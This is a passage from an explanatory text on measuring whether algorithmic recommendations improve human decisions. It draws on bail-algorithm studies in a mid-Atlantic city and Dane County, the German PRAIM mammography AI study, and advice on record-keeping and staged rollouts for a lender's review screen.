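Appeals also bring refused cases back for review. Suppose a health insurer refuses 10,000 requests for treatment. Patients appeal 1,000 of them, and the insurer reverses 800. The reversal rate on appeal is 80%, but that doesn't mean 80% of all the refusals were wrong.

If the appeals process always reaches the right answer, 800 refusals were wrong and 200 were right. Nobody has checked the other 9,000, so the error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all of those were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

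Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among patients who don't. But some patients with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal, or may not know that they can. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the original reviewer made a mistake, because the patient may have sent in a document that the reviewer never had.

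The insurer could narrow the range by auditing a random sample of 300 of the 9,000 refusals that nobody appealed. If 60 were wrong, it would estimate 1,800 errors among the 9,000 and 2,600 among all refusals, an error rate of 26%.

An insurer that introduces a new display should interpret reversal rates with particular care. If a red label causes 500 more wrong refusals and none of those patients appeals, the number of reversals stays the same, so the insurer won't see the problem in its appeals data.

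### Whether judges' overrides beat the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang use differences between lenient and strict judges to measure the quality of bail overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone doesn't count for or against a judge. For example, if a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again, the study compares that 12 with the number who would have done so if the court had released the 70 defendants the algorithm rated safest.

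The judge will have detained some of the 70 people the algorithm would release, so how they would have behaved is unknown. The researchers estimate this from a trend across judges, to whom cases are assigned more or less at random. Suppose misconduct among defendants with low scores is 10% for judges who release 70% of them, 11% for those who release 80% and 12% for those who release 90%. Extending the line suggests 13% for a judge who released all of them. This method allows for differences in skill between judges, but it depends on the trend continuing where there are few or no judges to observe. The results were similar when the researchers fitted the trend in other ways.

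The 2023 working paper estimates that judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm's decisions at the same release rates. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than random when they overrode the algorithm. The version published in 2025 still finds that only one judge in ten made better decisions than the algorithm when overriding it.

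The better judges had similar politics and experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

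These findings are strong evidence against assuming that human overrides correct an algorithm's mistakes. They don't show what would happen if the city made overriding harder, because the 2.4-point figure covers all the overrides together, and a longer form might stop mostly good ones.

### The Dane County trial

Researchers can avoid relying on differences between judges by randomising who sees the recommendation, as they did in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether to require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, based on their age and criminal history. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

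Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that court staff in the trial calculated the scores for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors couldn't manipulate them. The commissioner always had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

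*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The table is based on the case counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner agreed with a recommended signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
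| Commissioner agreed with recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Commissioner agreed overall | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |
| Commissioner imposed cash bail | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

Showing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but the share of people given cash bail hardly changed. This is probably because the recommendation shifted some decisions towards release and a similar number towards bail. An official who tracked only the bail rate would have concluded that showing the recommendation had no effect.

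The marginal-harm ratio doesn't work here because some decisions moved toward cash bail and others moved away from it. Imai and colleagues report that the share of people who committed a new crime was 0.7 percentage points lower when the commissioner saw the printout. Dividing that by the 0.4-point rise in cash bail would suggest that each added bail decision prevented almost two people from committing crimes, which is impossible.

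Ben-Michael and colleagues instead compare two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed none on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, they can't count the second kind directly, since nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. But random assignment means that the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If more of these people receive signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must have received needless cash bail in that group. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in needless bail between the groups without knowing how much there was in either.

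The counts from Imai and colleagues show how this works:

| | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The first row shows a fall of about one point in visible mistakes, and the second implies a fall of about 0.7 points in needless cash bail. Total mistakes therefore fell by just under two points, but the margin of error on this simple comparison is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the details of each case and also found no significant change. The trial gives no evidence that the recommendation helped, but these interim data can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

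The final results are similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the tool moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner could see the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. Bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. Across the whole trial, 28% of people committed a new crime when the commissioner could see the scores and 27% when the scores were hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

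Griffin and colleagues offer two best guesses at the reasons. One is that the scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under stricter terms such as low cash bail.

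If that 5% is roughly right, even a large change in decisions would barely affect outcomes. A display that moved ten more people in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent about one new crime per 200 people. Researchers would need about 120,000 cases in each group to detect that drop, from 27% to 26.5%.

The 5% figure also changes what a "correct" decision means. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released on a signature bond, including someone who would pay the bail and commit the same crime. They acknowledge that their method covers only what would happen after a signature bond.

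The trial may also violate the condition that the display affects outcomes only through the bail decision. Prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the printout too, and it included a recommended level of supervision. If the printout led commissioners to order more check-ins, the check-ins could have affected defendants' behaviour even when the bail decision stayed the same.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the tool every time would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did. Angelova and colleagues, in contrast, found that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. They held the release rate constant, while the Dane County comparison used the tool's own cut-off, which was harsher than the commissioners'. This may explain the different results, because a tool can rank people well and still make many mistakes if its designers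 set the cut-off badly. The Dane County scores may also have been worse.

### AI tags and second looks in German breast screening

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI came from Vara, a German company that employed some of the researchers.

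The software tagged scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if it rated them clearly unsuspicious. It also had a "safety net" alert, which appeared only after the radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious, and only if the AI had rated that scan highly suspicious. The alert marked the area of concern and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That compares well with most of the alerts discussed earlier. However, the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway, so the AI didn't necessarily find 204 that people would have missed. The figures also don't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. If a woman whose alert was rejected wasn't recalled for another reason, any cancer would be found only later.

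After adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found the following rates per 1,000 women:

| | With AI | Without AI | Relative difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |
| All cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Invasive cancers found | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to +21.3%) |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6% to +116.8%) |

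The AI helped find one extra cancer per 1,000 women without increasing recalls, but more than half of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these growths would never have caused harm, so finding them can mean unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers found could be due to chance. It will take years to learn whether the AI saved lives, because that requires data on later outcomes such as advanced cancers and deaths.

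Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each scan whether to use the AI screen, so the study was not randomised. A woman was included in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used it. The AI had rated 59.4% of scans in that group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the other group, where radiologists couldn't see its ratings. The researchers adjusted for the AI's rating and for which radiologists read the scans.

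The result depends heavily on the adjustment. Before it, the AI group had more recalls than the other group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and only 0.4 more detected cancers per 1,000. To check for remaining bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8%, close to the zero they expected. However, the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check does not rule out a bias large enough to account for much of the 17.6%.

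The "normal" tags might also have made radiologists less careful. Among scans that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 women in the other group. At the other group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. This comparison is crude because the numbers are small and radiologists may have chosen the AI screen for easier cases. But we would expect this pattern if a reassuring tag led some radiologists to miss cancers, and it would not show up in a total that combines the effects of the tags and the safety net.

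In the AI group, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. The study has no reading times without the AI, so some of that difference may be because the tagged scans were easier to read. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag and found cancer in 20 of them, about one in 95, compared with about one in seven for all recalls in the study.

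### What to record

An organisation can link decisions to outcomes later only if it stores enough information when each decision is made. For the lender's screen, a useful record would include:

| Record | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, the cut-off and the screen | Whether an update came before a change in decisions |
| Prediction, recommendation and default | Whether the reviewer departed from the advice, the default or both |
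| Colours, scores and warnings on display | What the reviewer could have responded to |
| Time spent and documents opened | Whether the reviewer had a chance to check |
| Initial view, if the reviewer gave one | Whether the advice changed the reviewer's mind |
| Final decision and any later reversal | What happened to the applicant |
| Outcome and its date | Whether the decision turned out well |

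Asking reviewers for an initial view can change how they treat advice, so the lender might ask for one in only a random tenth of cases. Time is also an imperfect guide, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

### Rolling out a display in stages

A lender with 12 offices could introduce the new screen in two offices a month, in random order. For several months, it could compare offices that had switched with offices that hadn't, and stop if something went wrong. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a rollout of another breast-screening AI that started at one centre, moved to several and then went fully live. Stages like these limit the damage from a bad system. But if managers choose the most enthusiastic office to go first, its results may not predict results elsewhere.

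Once every office has switched, none is left on the old screen for comparison. The lender can avoid this by keeping a random 10% of applications on the old screen. The Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that random assignment in the county was ending after two and a half years. Without random assignment, any later change in how commissioners responded to the scores would be much harder to measure.

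Detecting a change in outcomes takes a larger comparison group than detecting a change in decisions. In the loan example, the new default setting raises the share of applications granted from 60% to 70%, which a test could detect with about 350 applications per screen. Loan defaults rise from 2.4% to 3.6% of applications, which takes about 3,200 per screen to detect. A lender that stops the test as soon as it sees the effect on grants will probably never detect the increase in loan defaults.

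Outcomes also take time to appear. If the lender compares two years of repayments on old loans with six months on new ones, the new screen will look safe because few borrowers have had time to default. The lender should follow both groups for the same length of time, as the Dane County researchers did by tracking people for two years. Missed first payments might give an earlier warning, but only if they predicted defaults in the past.

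### Separating the screen from the model and the cases

An organisation that updates its model and its screen together will struggle to separate their effects, as happened with ICE's detention tool. The organisation should change them at different times, or randomly assign cases to all four combinations of old and new model and screen.

The lender can use the retained group to identify changes unrelated to the screen. Suppose the grant rate falls from 70% to 65% on the new screen and from 60% to 55% on the old one. The gap is still ten points, so the screen's effect hasn't changed, and the lender should look for a cause that affects both groups, such as a model update or weaker applicants. It can then run the old and new models on the same stored applications. If they make the same recommendations, the update isn't the cause. If the old model recommends more refusals for this month's applicants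 than for last month's, the applicants have probably changed.

A change in the cases can make a model unsuitable even if the software hasn't changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers tested Google's mammography AI on old scans from five British screening services, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new cases differed enough that the researchers had to adjust the AI's threshold. A silent trial like this can reveal the problem before any reviewer sees a recommendation.

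Before the rollout starts, the lender should decide what result would make it restore the old default setting. If a failed loan loses ten times what a repaid loan earns, the added loans lose money overall once more than one in 11 (9.1%) fail. Their estimated failure rate is 12%, but even with 10,000 applications on each screen, the margin of error would be nearly five points either way. The lender might therefore have to decide before it can be sure that the added loans lose money.
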